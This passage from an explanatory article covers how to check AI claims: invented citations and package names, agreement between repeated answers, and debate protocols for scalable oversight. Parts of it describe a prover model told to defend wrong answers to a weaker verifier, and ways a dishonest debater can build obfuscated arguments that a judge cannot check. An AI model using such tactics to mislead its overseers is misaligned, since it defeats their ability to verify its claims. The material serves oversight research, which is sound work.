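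Asking a model how confident it is may now work about as well as comparing its answers. A common measure is the AUC, the chance that a test rates a randomly chosen wrong answer as more suspect than a randomly chosen right one. Guessing scores 0.5. In *HalluScan* (2026), stated confidence scored 0.688 and agreement among five answers scored 0.638, but the order reversed when the averages gave equal weight to every combination of model and subject. Results also depend heavily on the task. In *OpenHalDet* (2026), one version of SelfCheckGPT scored 81.0 on mathematics but only 55.4 on computer code, with the same small Llama model.

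### Does this paper exist, and who wrote it?

When an AI system cites a paper, it claims that a paper with that title exists. Such claims are common in everyday use and unusually easy to check. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates papers that do not exist from real papers cited with the wrong authors, year or journal. The tests below are mainly about nonexistent papers.

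Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?*, had six models list five titles on each of 200 computer science topics. They counted a title as invented if a Bing search for the exact words found nothing. Four computer scientists then checked 100 of GPT-4's titles by hand, and each agreed with Bing on at least 99.

The researchers compared two ways of testing a title by questions alone:

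- The direct test asks the model whether the paper exists. They asked ten times and scored the title by the share of "yes" answers.
- The indirect test asks the model who wrote the paper, three times in separate conversations. The model then estimates how far the lists of authors overlap.

The indirect test borrows from police interviews, in which detectives question witnesses separately and ask what the suspect was holding rather than whether it was a gun. A model that tends to answer "yes" can do so every time it is asked whether a paper exists, but it is less likely to make up the same authors three times. When asked who wrote "Communication Complexity and Applications: A Survey", a model named four people in one conversation and three entirely different people in another.

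GPT-4 invented 46.8% of its titles, and the other models invented between 59.6% and 76.7%. The two tests performed about equally well for GPT-4, with an AUC of 0.887 for the best direct wording and 0.878 for the indirect test. The indirect test did better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model. Combining the tests gave the best results for every model, though neither test alone worked well on the smaller ones.

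The indirect test failed when an invented title resembled a famous one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and all three times named its authors as Hillier and Lieberman, who wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*. The test can also reject a real paper if the model recognizes the title but cannot recall who wrote it.

### How often models invent sources now

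In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models for references without letting them search the web, then looked them up in three scholarly databases. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) studied models that could search. They counted a web address as invented if it failed to load and the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages, had no copy.

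Programmers face the same problem with packages, ready-made software that they install by name from a public registry. If a model recommends a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and fill the package with malicious code. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) collected 199,840 answers from five models to programming questions and checked the package names against the registries.

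| Existence claim | Source | Models | Share invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paper has this title | Agrawal and colleagues | Six, from 2023 or earlier | 46.8–76.7% |
| A paper matches this reference | Naser | Ten, without web search | 11.4–56.8% |
| A page has this address | Rao and colleagues | Ten, with web search | 3.0–13.3% |
| A package has this name | Churilov | Five, released October 2025 to March 2026 | 3.6–5.0% |

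The rows count different things, so they do not show a steady decline. In Naser's test, GPT-5-mini invented 11.4% of its references, compared with 45.3% for the older GPT-4o-mini, but Claude Haiku 4.5 invented 56.8%, up from 48.8% for Haiku 3.5. For packages, the best model Churilov tested was no better than the best model of 2024, which invented 3.59%. Open-weight models have improved much more, from an average of 21.7% in 2024 to 4.8% for the one Churilov tested.

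Agents that search the web in many steps can also invent sources. Google's "deep research" agent invented 13.3% of the web addresses it cited, while OpenAI's invented 3.5%. Rao and colleagues suggest that OpenAI's agent may cite only pages it has visited, but they could not inspect either system to check.

### Why agreement is evidence

Suppose a model cites a paper and names its authors, and the user then asks three more times who wrote the paper, each time in a new conversation. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that each new answer agrees with the original 95% of the time if the paper is real and 20% of the time if the model made it up.

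One agreement is then 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as likely for a real paper as for an invented one. If the answers are independent, three agreements are 4.75³, or about 107, times as likely. A user who first thought the paper equally likely to be real or invented should now put the odds that it is real at about 107 to 1.

A disagreement is stronger evidence in the other direction, because it is 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely for an invented paper as for a real one. Two agreements and one disagreement therefore favor "real" by only 4.75²/16, or about 1.4 to 1, so the user's odds that the paper is real change little.

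If the model repeats both its inventions and facts 95% of the time, each agreement leaves the odds unchanged, so even a hundred agreements would provide no evidence that it is reporting a fact.

The operations research book points to a problem between these extremes. Suppose one invented title in ten is so close to a famous book that the model names that book's authors every time. For the other nine, each new answer agrees 11% of the time. The average agreement rate for invented papers is still about 20%, but they now pass all three questions about 10% of the time instead of 0.8%. Three agreements favor "real" by about 8.5 to 1 rather than 107 to 1. Asking more often cannot raise the odds above 10 to 1, because one invention in ten will always pass.

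To judge how strongly agreement between answers supports a claim, the user would therefore need to know how often the model gives the same invented answer every time it is asked, which an average rate of agreement does not measure. She also needs to ask each time in a new conversation, because the model can copy an earlier answer if it can see it. This is why the challenger in a two-sided debate questions isolated copies. Cohen and colleagues instead gave the examinee the earlier exchange as context, so it had a chance to keep its answers consistent.

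### Asking other models

Another model may not repeat the same mistake. In Naser's data, 95.6% of the works cited by at least three models were real, compared with 88.9% of the works that one model cited in at least two of three attempts. The comparison is rough because the thresholds differ. Both filters probably also favor well-known works, since several models are unlikely to cite the same obscure paper.

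*Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (Goel, Schwartz and Qi, 2025) applies the idea to whole answers. The system rewords the original question in several ways and gives the versions to different models. A judge model then compares each sentence of the answer being tested with each of the new answers, and marks it as supported, contradicted or neither. An answer fails if the combined marks count against any of its sentences.

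On 847 human-checked answers, the system caught 53.2% of the faulty ones, and 83.8% of its rejections were right. When all the comparison answers came from one model, it caught 51.8%, and 77.2% of its rejections were right. Using several models reduced false alarms but caught hardly any more mistakes. The system also did better than GPT-4 judging with retrieved reference material, which caught 51.1% of faulty answers and was right in 64.3% of its rejections. That comparison is weak evidence on whether looking things up helps, because the GPT-4 results came from an older study and the new system used newer models.

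*Too Consistent to Detect* offers some support for using a second model. Models often differ in the mistakes they repeat every time, and adding evidence from a second model's internal activity made those mistakes easier to detect.

However, different models sometimes invent the same names. Churilov found 104 package names that all five models, from four companies, had invented. More than half were one character away from a real package's name. Churilov suggests that the models learned from the same tutorials and posts, which sometimes call a package by an informal name. A programmer who accepted any name that several models suggest could still install a package with one of these invented names.

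### Questioning an argument

Zhang and colleagues report simulations in which one model, the verifier, questions the reasoning of another, the prover. The prover answers a multiple-choice question and lists smaller claims that support its answer. The verifier can accept the answer, reject it or challenge the weakest part, and the prover can add support or change its answer. The researchers wanted to know whether answers that the verifier accepted without change were more often right.

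They used the 198 graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond and 513 questions from the harder Humanity's Last Exam. The last column of the table shows the acceptance rate for right answers divided by the rate for wrong ones. Acceptance should multiply the odds that an answer is right by this ratio, like the 4.75 in the example about authors.

| Questions | Prover / verifier | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Factor |
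|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 101 of 151 | 7 of 47 | 4.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-5.4 / GPT-5.4-mini | 83 of 153 | 2 of 45 | 12 |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemini 3.1 Pro / Flash-Lite | 109 of 190 | 3 of 8 | 1.5 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Claude Sonnet 4.6 / Haiku 4.5 | 24 of 96 | 134 of 417 | 0.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | GPT-5.5 / Gemini 3.1 Pro | 158 of 215 | 110 of 298 | 2.0 |

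The Gemini and GPT results on GPQA are based on very few wrong answers, so their factors are uncertain. The change in the Claude pair is clearer. On GPQA, 93.5% of the answers that Haiku accepted were right, against 51.1% of the rest. On Humanity's Last Exam, 15% of the accepted answers were right, against 22% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the verifier may lack the knowledge to check the harder claims and may challenge only those it partly understands.

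They also tested deliberate deception on GPQA. Sonnet received the right answer to each question and instructions to defend a wrong one. Haiku was not told this. It accepted 12 of the 198 wrong answers (6.1%). When the instructions added that the verifier was a smaller model and that Sonnet should keep up a convincing defense, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). That increase, too, could be due to chance.

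Haiku accepted a larger share of Sonnet's honest mistakes (7 of 47, or 15%) than of deliberate lies. The numbers are small, but the difference has a plausible explanation. The deceptive prover had to defend wrong answers to easy questions as well as hard ones. Honest mistakes occur mostly on hard questions, where the verifier is also more likely to be wrong. A low acceptance rate for deliberate lies therefore doesn't show that a verifier will catch honest mistakes.

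Unlike the organizer of the conference schedule, none of these verifiers used checks with a known chance of exposing a false answer, so the guarantees for that kind of review do not apply. *Trust but Verify* (2026), which introduced the method, presents it as a way to select answers and does not claim that it makes them more accurate. Someone who used only the accepted answers from the Claude pair on GPQA would need another way to handle the other 90 questions, and Sonnet's final answers to about half of those were right.

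### Looking it up instead

To check whether a paper or package exists, the user can usually look up the name instead of questioning the model. Agrawal and colleagues say that a publication index would detect invented references more accurately than their tests, which they call "only partially reliable and impractically expensive". They used references to study how models invent things in general, including cases where no index exists.

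Models can also look up sources themselves. Rao and colleagues gave models a small program that checks whether a web address works and whether the Wayback Machine has a copy. The share of dead addresses fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smaller GPT-5-nano ran the program but kept proposing addresses that the program had flagged, in some cases for 14 rounds. With the three stronger models, the program still could not classify 10% to 20% of addresses, often because a site blocked automated visitors.

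A matching database record is evidence that a cited paper exists, but a search that finds nothing may only mean that the database is incomplete. When Naser had a model with web search recheck 75 references that databases had failed to confirm, it found that eight were real.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references from scientific papers. Their first search failed to match 4.9%. They removed non-academic sources, cleaned up badly extracted titles and tried Google Scholar, but some references still had no match. Some references had also gone unmatched before language models came into wide use, so they took that earlier rate as a baseline and counted only the excess. They estimate that the four collections they studied gained 146,932 invented references in 2025.

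Such totals depend heavily on the method used. Zhao and colleagues estimate that in August 2025 about one reference in 370 was invented in PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical papers. A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University searched the same archive for individual cited titles that appeared in none of four databases. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* gives the team's rate for the end of 2025 as 51.3 invented references per 10,000 papers. At about 39 references per paper, that is roughly one reference in 7,700, or about a twentieth of the other estimate. Both teams found a steep rise from mid-2024, and this finding is better supported than either total.

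A record can also have the right name but describe a different thing. *Names Can Hurt* (2026) looked up 179 package names that a detector had flagged as invented. About half did exist in the registry for the programming language Python, either as low-quality lookalikes or as names that someone had registered because they resemble a real package's name. The list includes "skimage", which is easily confused with the real package scikit-image.

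Of the 2,282 names that Churilov's models had invented, 25 became real packages within about six months, and at least one of them contained malware. A programmer who looked up one of those 25 names afterwards would find a record, even though the model had made up the name before the package existed. It can help to ask the model what the package does and who maintains it before looking it up, and then compare the answers with the record.

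A lookup also needs a name. If a model answers that no package does a certain job, the programmer has nothing to search for in the registry. She can ask which packages it considered and look for one it missed, but if it keeps answering "none", that shows only that its answers are consistent.

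## When neither side can find the flaw

The programmer who keeps hearing that no package does a certain job could ask a second model to look for one. She can look up any package it names, but if it names none, there may be no such package, or both models may have missed it. A judge who relies on a challenger faces the same uncertainty when the challenger finds no flaw, and a dishonest prover can make this worse by choosing an argument whose error is very hard to find.

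Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, call an argument *obfuscated* when it contains an error that neither side can locate with reasonable effort. Both debaters may know that the conclusion is false, but the honest one cannot say which step to reject.

### A number with no factors

Their simplest example is a debate about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, the product of two large primes. A primality test quickly shows that the number has factors without finding them, but nobody knows an efficient way to find them on an ordinary computer.

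The dishonest debater claims that there are no factors and supports this with two sub-claims:

1. No prime factor is smaller than X.
2. No prime factor is larger than X.

The dishonest debater picks X so that, as far as either debater can tell, the two sub-claims are equally likely to be true. The honest debater knows from the primality test that at least one is false, but it can't always tell which. If it could, it could factor the number by repeatedly narrowing the range.

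The honest debater defends its own answer with a proof that the primality test works. The proof also has two parts: a certain lemma is true, and the lemma implies that the test is always right when it reports a factor. The dishonest debater can give the same reply, that it doesn't know which part is wrong but one of them must be. As the debaters break each argument into smaller steps, the judge sees much the same exchange, with one side saying that a step is correct and the other saying that it has a small chance of being wrong. Any step the judge checks will be correct in the honest argument and almost always correct in the dishonest one.

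As with a search of the archive, an opponent's failure to find an error is good evidence only if the opponent would probably have found an error that was there. Barnes and Christiano think an honest debater might win this debate by explaining that checking the proof is much easier than factoring the number, so failing to find a mistake in the proof is stronger evidence than failing to factor the number. The problem is serious when the honest debater has no such explanation.

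### How to build one

The researchers found obfuscated arguments in their debates between people about physics puzzles. As far as they could tell, a dishonest debater could construct one for every question they studied. The debater asserts a sub-claim that would support the false answer and has about a 50% chance of being true even though that answer is wrong, then defends it with further sub-claims chosen in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has collected enough false assumptions to reach the false answer easily.

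Barnes and Christiano also give a version in formal logic. To defend a false statement F, the debater picks a statement A that is as likely to be true as false, and asserts "A" and "if A, then F". Together these imply F, and exactly one of them is false. The debater then splits "A" into "if B, then A" and "if (if B, then A), then A", where B is another statement with even odds, and splits "if A, then F" in the same way. Exactly one of the four statements is now false, and it is equally likely to be any of them. Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 statements, of which one is false, so a judge who checks a single statement has less than a 0.1% chance of picking the false one.

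An honest argument can look just as bad. In one pair of honest physics arguments the researchers wrote out, each argument had about 30 steps with less than half of it expanded. The largest disagreement at any final step was between probabilities of 96% and about 100%. To favor the honest side, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident, which is hard for someone chosen for not knowing much physics.

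A reader suggested that the honest debater could start a second debate about whether the opponent's argument is obfuscated. But an expert who has spent years solving similar problems may distrust an approach because it feels messy, and that is hard to justify to a judge step by step. Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if a random search would find any flaw in it. This holds if the argument is short or stays correct unless many of its steps are wrong.

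### Probabilities instead of a search

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* describes a protocol in which the challenger does not have to find the error. The challenger, here called the *estimator*, says how likely each sub-claim is to be true, and the prover has to show that these probabilities are wrong. At the start, the prover answers the question and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Each round then goes like this:

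1. The prover says whether the estimator's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into sub-claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
3. A random draw from these probabilities picks one combination, and the two sides work out whether the claim would then be true. The prover gains the difference between this result and the estimator's earlier probability if it predicted the direction correctly, and loses it otherwise.
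4. The prover picks one sub-claim, which becomes the claim for the next round.

In the last round, the judge answers the remaining claim. The prover gains or loses the difference between that answer and the estimator's probability, and the estimator's score changes by the opposite amount.

Suppose the prover claims that a number is prime when it is actually the product of two primes. The prover divides the numbers up to its square root into 100 ranges and says that none contains a prime factor, when exactly one does. The estimator has run the primality test, so it gives the prover's claim a probability of 0. It then says that exactly one range contains a factor and that all 100 are equally likely, which makes each sub-claim 99% likely to be true. These answers are consistent, so the prover gains nothing by comparing them. If it picks a range blindly and says that 99% is too low, and the judge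 can settle that range, it gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so on average it gains nothing. To do better, it would need information about where the factor is.

The same method can defeat an honest prover. If the number is prime, a dishonest estimator can give the same probabilities. It has denied a true claim outright, but each of its 100 probabilities is wrong by only one percentage point, so the prover can gain only 0.01 by exposing any one error.

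The protocol therefore requires honest provers to use *stable* arguments. An argument is ρ-stable if, whenever each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *e*, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × *e*. With the 100 ranges, a 1% chance of error in each sub-claim can make the conclusion certain to be wrong, so ρ is 100. The rewards grow by a factor of ρ each round, so although an honest prover may lose a little early on, it gains more once the estimator or the judge answers correctly.

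After *d* rounds of splitting, an honest prover that has a ρ-stable argument and can answer every sub-claim has an expected reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹, whatever the estimator does. For any prover, some estimator limits the average reward to 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ times the share of questions the prover answers correctly, plus a small error term. This limit also holds for unstable arguments, so they do not help a dishonest prover. But a prover that has a true answer but can defend it only with an unstable argument loses.

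These guarantees hold on average over a collection of questions, so the protocol may still reward a wrong answer to a particular one. They also apply at a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which the prover commits to a strategy first and the estimator then chooses its best reply. In training, developers would have to update the estimator several times for each update to the prover so that the estimator keeps up.

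The proof shows that a good estimator exists without giving a way to find it. It constructs the estimator by repeated small corrections, and each correction requires the right answers, which nobody has. The bound on the estimator's computation also grows by a factor of 8 for each sub-claim in a round, which is a factor of about a billion for ten sub-claims and about 10⁸¹ for ninety.

The first version of the paper, from June 2025, defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three researchers who found and repaired the error are co-authors of the July 2026 revision. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) had summarized the first version in a post, *Prover-Estimator Debate*. Barnes replied below it that the protocol did not solve the original examples, because it excludes any argument in which every step has to be correct. The repaired definition also excludes these arguments.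 Barnes had always seen the problem as one of completeness, because a judge can avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but will then ignore many honest arguments too.

### Measuring how easily a lie can hide

The three researchers then worked with Brown-Cohen on a simpler protocol. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a version in which the challenger draws a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that depend only on the form of the argument. The challenger does not need to know or estimate which sub-claims are false.

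Their main example is a claim that most published papers on some question support a certain assumption. Suppose there are 90 papers and the prover says that 60 of them support it. A majority is at least 46. If the claim is false, at most 45 papers support the assumption, so the prover must have lied about at least 15 of the 60. A challenger that draws one of those 60 papers at random has at least a 1/4 chance of picking one that the prover lied about.

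If the prover says that only 46 papers support the assumption, one lie is enough to reverse the result, and the challenger's chance of picking that lie falls to 1/46.

Li and colleagues generalize this with *fractional block sensitivity*, written ρ. They start from the prover's answers to the sub-claims. A *sensitive block* is a set of sub-claims for which changing all the answers would change the conclusion. Any 15 of the 60 papers form one. The value of ρ is the solution of a linear program, which here means finding the largest total that certain weights can reach:

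- Each sensitive block B gets a weight *w*(B) of zero or more.
- For each sub-claim, the weights of all the blocks that contain it add up to at most 1.
- ρ is the largest possible total of the weights *w*(B).

The same number is also the solution of a second program, called the dual, which puts weights on the sub-claims instead:

- Each sub-claim *i* gets a weight *t*(*i*) of zero or more.
- In every sensitive block, the weights of the sub-claims add up to at least 1.
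- ρ is the smallest possible total of the weights *t*(*i*).

For the 90 papers, ρ is exactly 4. It is at least 4 because we can divide the 60 into four blocks of 15 and give each block a weight of 1. To show that it is at most 4, we give each of the 60 papers a weight of 1/15 and the other 30 a weight of 0. Every sensitive block contains at least 15 of the 60, so its weights add up to at least 1, and the weights of all 90 papers add up to 60/15 = 4.

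This ρ is the same quantity as the stability number in prover-estimator debate. To reverse the majority while changing its probability for each paper as little as possible, an estimator would have to assign each of the 60 a 1/4 probability of being wrong.

### Drawing a sub-claim

Before the debate, the two sides agree on a limit for ρ and on a simple rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote. They then proceed as follows:

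1. The prover answers the question.
2. It splits the claim into sub-claims and answers each of them. If these answers do not lead to its answer for the claim under the agreed rule, it loses.
3. The challenger solves the dual program for the prover's answers. If ρ is above the limit, the prover loses.
4. Otherwise, the challenger draws a sub-claim, choosing each with probability *t*(*i*) divided by the total of all the weights. That sub-claim becomes the next claim, and the two sides return to step 2.
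5. After *d* levels, the judge answers the remaining leaf question. The prover wins if its answer matches the judge's.

An honest prover that can answer every sub-claim and stay within the limit always wins. If the prover's answer to the original question is wrong, it loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, where ρ is now the agreed limit. To see why, suppose the prover has given a wrong answer to the current claim, and let B be the set of sub-claims it has answered wrongly. Correcting all the answers in B would give the right conclusion, which differs from the prover's, so B is a sensitive block. The weights in B therefore add up to at least 1, while all the weights together add up to at most ρ, so the challenger draws a sub-claim from B with probability at least 1/ρ. If it does, the prover is again defending a wrong answer at the next level, and the same argument applies. With probability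 at least 1/ρᵈ, this continues down to a leaf question, where the judge's answer shows that the prover is wrong.

With ρ = 4 and three levels, one run catches a lie with probability at least 1/64. The sides can repeat the debate with new random draws, and the judge can reject the claim as soon as the prover loses once, because an honest prover never loses. The probability that *n* runs all miss a lie is at most (63/64)ⁿ, which falls below 5% at 191 runs. The judge answers 191 leaf questions in those runs, while a full tree with 90 sub-claims under each claim would have 90³ = 729,000 leaf questions.

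The savings depend on how clear the majority is. The table assumes three levels, with the same split at each:

| Sub-claims that the prover says are true | ρ | Chance of catching a lie per run | Runs for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 90, majority needed | 4 | 1/64 | 191 |
| 50 of 90, majority needed | 10 | 1/1,000 | 2,995 |
| 46 of 90, majority needed | 46 | 1/97,336 | About 292,000 |
| 90 of 90, all needed | 90 | 1/729,000 | About 2.2 million |

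In the last row, repeated draws make the procedure take three times as long as reading the whole tree.

Unlike prover-estimator debate, this protocol gives a guarantee for each individual question. Honest play is also a *dominant strategy* for both sides, the best choice whatever the opponent does. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. The honest prover still has to answer 270 sub-claims correctly in each run of the example.

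Chen and colleagues' single-prover test of robust computations also relies on random checks, but it draws them from the whole list of answers. For the 90 papers, such a draw would find a lie with probability at least 15/90, or 1/6. The dual program raises this to 1/4 by ignoring the 30 papers that the prover has conceded. Chen and colleagues need no challenger, and in their protocols for robust computations the number of checks does not multiply from level to level as ρᵈ does. However, the prover has to carry out the entire computation, and the two sides have to fix it in advance.

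### Why other protocols cannot do much better

Li and colleagues also prove that if the sensitivity is ρ at every step, a checker needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρᵈ human judgments to be right with probability at least 1 − ε, whether the claim is true or false. For ρ = 4, three levels and 95% accuracy, that is at least 58 judgments, compared with 191 in the protocol. The bound applies even if the checker sees the whole tree, has an honest challenger's help, can talk to the prover without limit and chooses each question based on earlier answers.

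To see why, suppose the claim is true and the checker asks at most *m* leaf questions. The sensitivity of the whole tree is at least ρᵈ, so many different blocks of leaf questions could reverse the conclusion if their answers changed. If we pick one of these blocks at random, in proportion to its weight *w*(B), each leaf question has at most a 1/ρᵈ chance of being in it. The checker therefore asks an average of at most *m*/ρᵈ questions inside the block, and at least one block must be at or below this average. If the right answers in that block change, the claim becomes false, but the checker sees a difference only if it asks a question inside the block, which happens with probability at most *m*/ρᵈ. When *m* is much smaller than ρᵈ, the checker will almost always give the same verdict on the true claim and the false one.

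The bound counts the challenger's questions as well as the judge's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues' doubly-efficient debate can reduce the judge's share to a single question when judgments are definite, but only because the debaters go through all the leaf questions themselves, 729,000 in the example, and predict what a person would say.

The proof also treats human judgment as an oracle, so an answer to one question reveals nothing about the answers to others. Sum-check avoids the bound because the verifier can compute directly with the definition of the claim. Li and colleagues think this is implausible for human judgment, because someone would have to "read the code" that produces it. They conclude that debate can cover more kinds of problems only if researchers relax the oracle assumption in some other way.

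### The cost of "none"

Li and colleagues do not discuss existence claims separately, but one can apply their definition to the archive of 1,000 documents. Each sub-claim is that a particular document reports a failure of part P.

Suppose the prover says one document does, and names document 412. It answers "yes" for that document and "no" for the other 999. The only way to make its conclusion false is to change the answer for document 412 and leave the rest alone, so the only sensitive block is that one document, and ρ is 1. The challenger always draws document 412. If the prover is lying, the engineer is certain to find out by opening it.

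If the prover says that none of the 1,000 documents reports a failure, it answers "no" for each one, and changing any one answer makes the conclusion false. Each document is therefore a sensitive block by itself and needs a weight of 1, so ρ is 1,000. Under any lower limit, the challenger can object to the form of the argument and win, even if all 1,000 answers are correct. If the two sides set the limit at 1,000, the challenger draws a document at random and has a 1/1,000 chance of finding a single exception. Catching it with 95% probability would take 2,995 runs, about three times the work of reading the whole archive.

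The prover could organize the denial in stages, with ten boxes of documents, ten folders in each box and ten documents in each folder. ρ is then 10 at each step, which would satisfy a limit of 10. But with three levels, the total is 10³, which is 1,000 again. Li and colleagues' lower bound implies that no way of questioning the two systems can avoid this. For 95% accuracy, someone has to make at least 900 judgments about documents.

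A weaker denial takes far fewer runs to check. Suppose the prover claims that fewer than 50 of the documents report a failure, and again answers "no" for all of them. If this claim is false, at least 50 answers are wrong, so ρ is 1,000/50 = 20, and 59 runs are enough for 95%. That may satisfy an engineer who wants to know whether part P fails often, but it is no use if a single failure matters.

Taking the majority view of five readers for each document would even raise ρ to about 1,667 (5,000/3), because three wrong readings out of 5,000 could overturn the denial.

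### A better argument than a list

A true denial can pass a tighter limit if the prover has another way to support it. Suppose the firm records every failure in a register. The prover can then make two sub-claims: the register has no entry for part P, and no failure report is missing from it. Both have to be true, so ρ is only 2.

Most of the difficulty is now in showing that no report is missing from the register, which is another non-existence claim. If the prover defends it by listing every report, ρ is large again. But perhaps twelve auditors have checked the register over the years, all of them found it complete, and both sides accept a majority verdict. At least six audits would have to be unsound to remove the majority, so ρ is 12/6 = 2 at this step too. One run would catch a lie with probability at least 1/4, and 11 runs would be enough for 95%.

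To get this saving, the engineer has to accept the rule that the register is complete if most audits find it complete. The theorem assumes that this rule gives the right conclusion whenever the sub-claims are true. But if all twelve auditors worked from the same incomplete list of reports, they could all audit carefully and still miss gaps in the register. Brown-Cohen and Irving raised the same difficulty in general terms in 2025. They argued that stable arguments exist wherever enough independent evidence supports the claims, but they did not know whether a judge given three pieces of evidence could tell if the pieces were independent.

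Mathematics has better rules of this kind. For example, a primality test with a proof can show that a number is prime without checking every range for factors. Structure in the oracle would also help, as it does in Chen and colleagues' protocol for low-degree polynomials. Li and colleagues' bound assumes no such structure, so it does not rule this out. But an archive of ordinary reports has no structure that anyone knows how to use.

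### A challenger that can find the exception

The value of ρ no longer matters if the challenger can search the archive itself and name document 412. If it names nothing, the engineer still needs a reason to think it would have found an exception if there were one. Barnes hopes for a protocol that could distinguish debates in which the debaters would easily see the flawed part of an argument from debates in which they would not.

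*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) proposes testing this with planted problems. In the factoring example, the challenger multiplies two primes it has chosen and asks a fresh copy of the prover whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy confidently gives a wrong answer, the challenger can use the factors to prove it wrong, which shows that the prover claims to know things it cannot work out.

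The planted problem has to look exactly like the real ones, or the prover can recognize it and admit that it doesn't know the answer. For some problems, nobody can produce convincing plants. For example, the "proof-of-work" puzzles that protect some digital currencies require finding an input for which a scrambling function gives a result of a prescribed form. Making up such a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. If any result is allowed, planting is easy because the challenger can pick an input, run the function and ask for an input that gives the same result.

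A reader also pointed out a simpler way out for the prover, which is for the copy to answer "I don't know" every time. That answer would count against the prover only if the planted problems were about as hard as the ones in the debate, and the researchers did not know how to state that condition precisely.

An engineer could use the same idea to test a challenger. She could add invented failure reports to copies of the archive, one at a time, and record how often the challenger finds them. Suppose it finds 95% of them, and a real report would be equally easy to find. Finding nothing in the real archive is then 20 times as likely if it contains no failure report as if it contains one. That ratio would be far too high if her invented reports all contained the word "failed" and the real one described a seal "worn beyond tolerance".

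## What experiments with judges have found

The engineer could plant invented failure reports to measure how often a challenger finds an exception. She still wouldn't know how often her own verdict is right after she hears both sides. Researchers measure judges' accuracy by giving them questions with known answers and counting the correct verdicts.

### Debates over a hidden text

Many experiments hide a text from the judge to imitate a judge who knows less than the AI systems. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by the researcher Julian Michael, describes a design in which two debaters read a short story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and argue for different answers to a question about it. The judge has not read the story, but the debaters can show certified quotations from it. In the consultancy version, a single debater is equally likely to argue for the right answer or the wrong one. A judge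 who guessed would be right half the time in either version.

A verified quotation proves that the story contains certain words, but no quotation can prove that the story never mentions something. Similarly, the debaters in the 2018 digit experiment could reveal ink but not blank space.

Parrish and colleagues (2022) found that debates of one or two turns did not help people answer such questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) found that debate beat consultancy when skilled people debated, but not when GPT-4 did. Khan and colleagues (2024) used language models optimized to be persuasive. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) reports that the human judges in that study were up to 88% accurate.

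Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) moved on to tasks such as mathematics, code and logic, in which the judge can see all the material. Debate's advantage over consultancy shrank, and it did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, take this to suggest that some of the earlier gain came from debaters finding evidence for the judge, not from better checking of arguments. Such help would still be valuable to the engineer, who has not read most of her archive.

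### Judges who already have an opinion

Rahman and colleagues recruited 68 judges with firm views, 34 who accepted mainstream science on COVID-19 and 34 who were skeptical of it. The judges assessed claims, for example that homemade cloth masks block viruses less well than surgical ones. The 121 claims came from a collection that experts had checked against journal articles. GPT-4o played the debaters and the consultant, and had reference sources to cite. The judges gave a verdict before and after reading three rounds of argument, during which they could ask questions.

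Debate raised judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1% over 448 sessions, while consultancy lowered it slightly, from 61.4% to 60.0%. Most of the difference came from the mainstream judges, who gained about 7 points from debate and lost about 7 from consultancy. The skeptics improved with both, and for them the difference between the two procedures could be due to chance.

The consultancy average combines very different situations:

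| Judge's first verdict | Consultant argued for | Sessions | Right second verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The truth | 135 | 89.6% |
| Wrong | The truth | 83 | 74.7% |
| Right | The falsehood | 140 | 49.3% |
| Wrong | The falsehood | 90 | 18.9% |

Consultants were somewhat more persuasive when they argued for the truth. Those arguing for the truth changed the minds of 75% of the judges who started out wrong, while those arguing for a falsehood changed the minds of 51% of the judges who started out right.

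As a group, the judges were right in 84% of the sessions with a truthful consultant and 37% of those with a misleading one. Their overall accuracy was 60% because the researchers assigned the consultant's side at random. If consultants chose their own side and were correct 70% of the time, the same rates would mean that judges were right about 70% of the time, as often as with debate. How much debate improves on consultancy therefore depends on how often a real AI system would argue for something false.

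Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic than consultancy did. The Brier score is the average squared gap between a judge's confidence and the outcome, so lower is better, and always answering "50%" scores 0.25. Judges did slightly better than that after a debate, scoring 0.231, and worse after a consultancy, scoring 0.335.

### Claims that a technology does or does not exist

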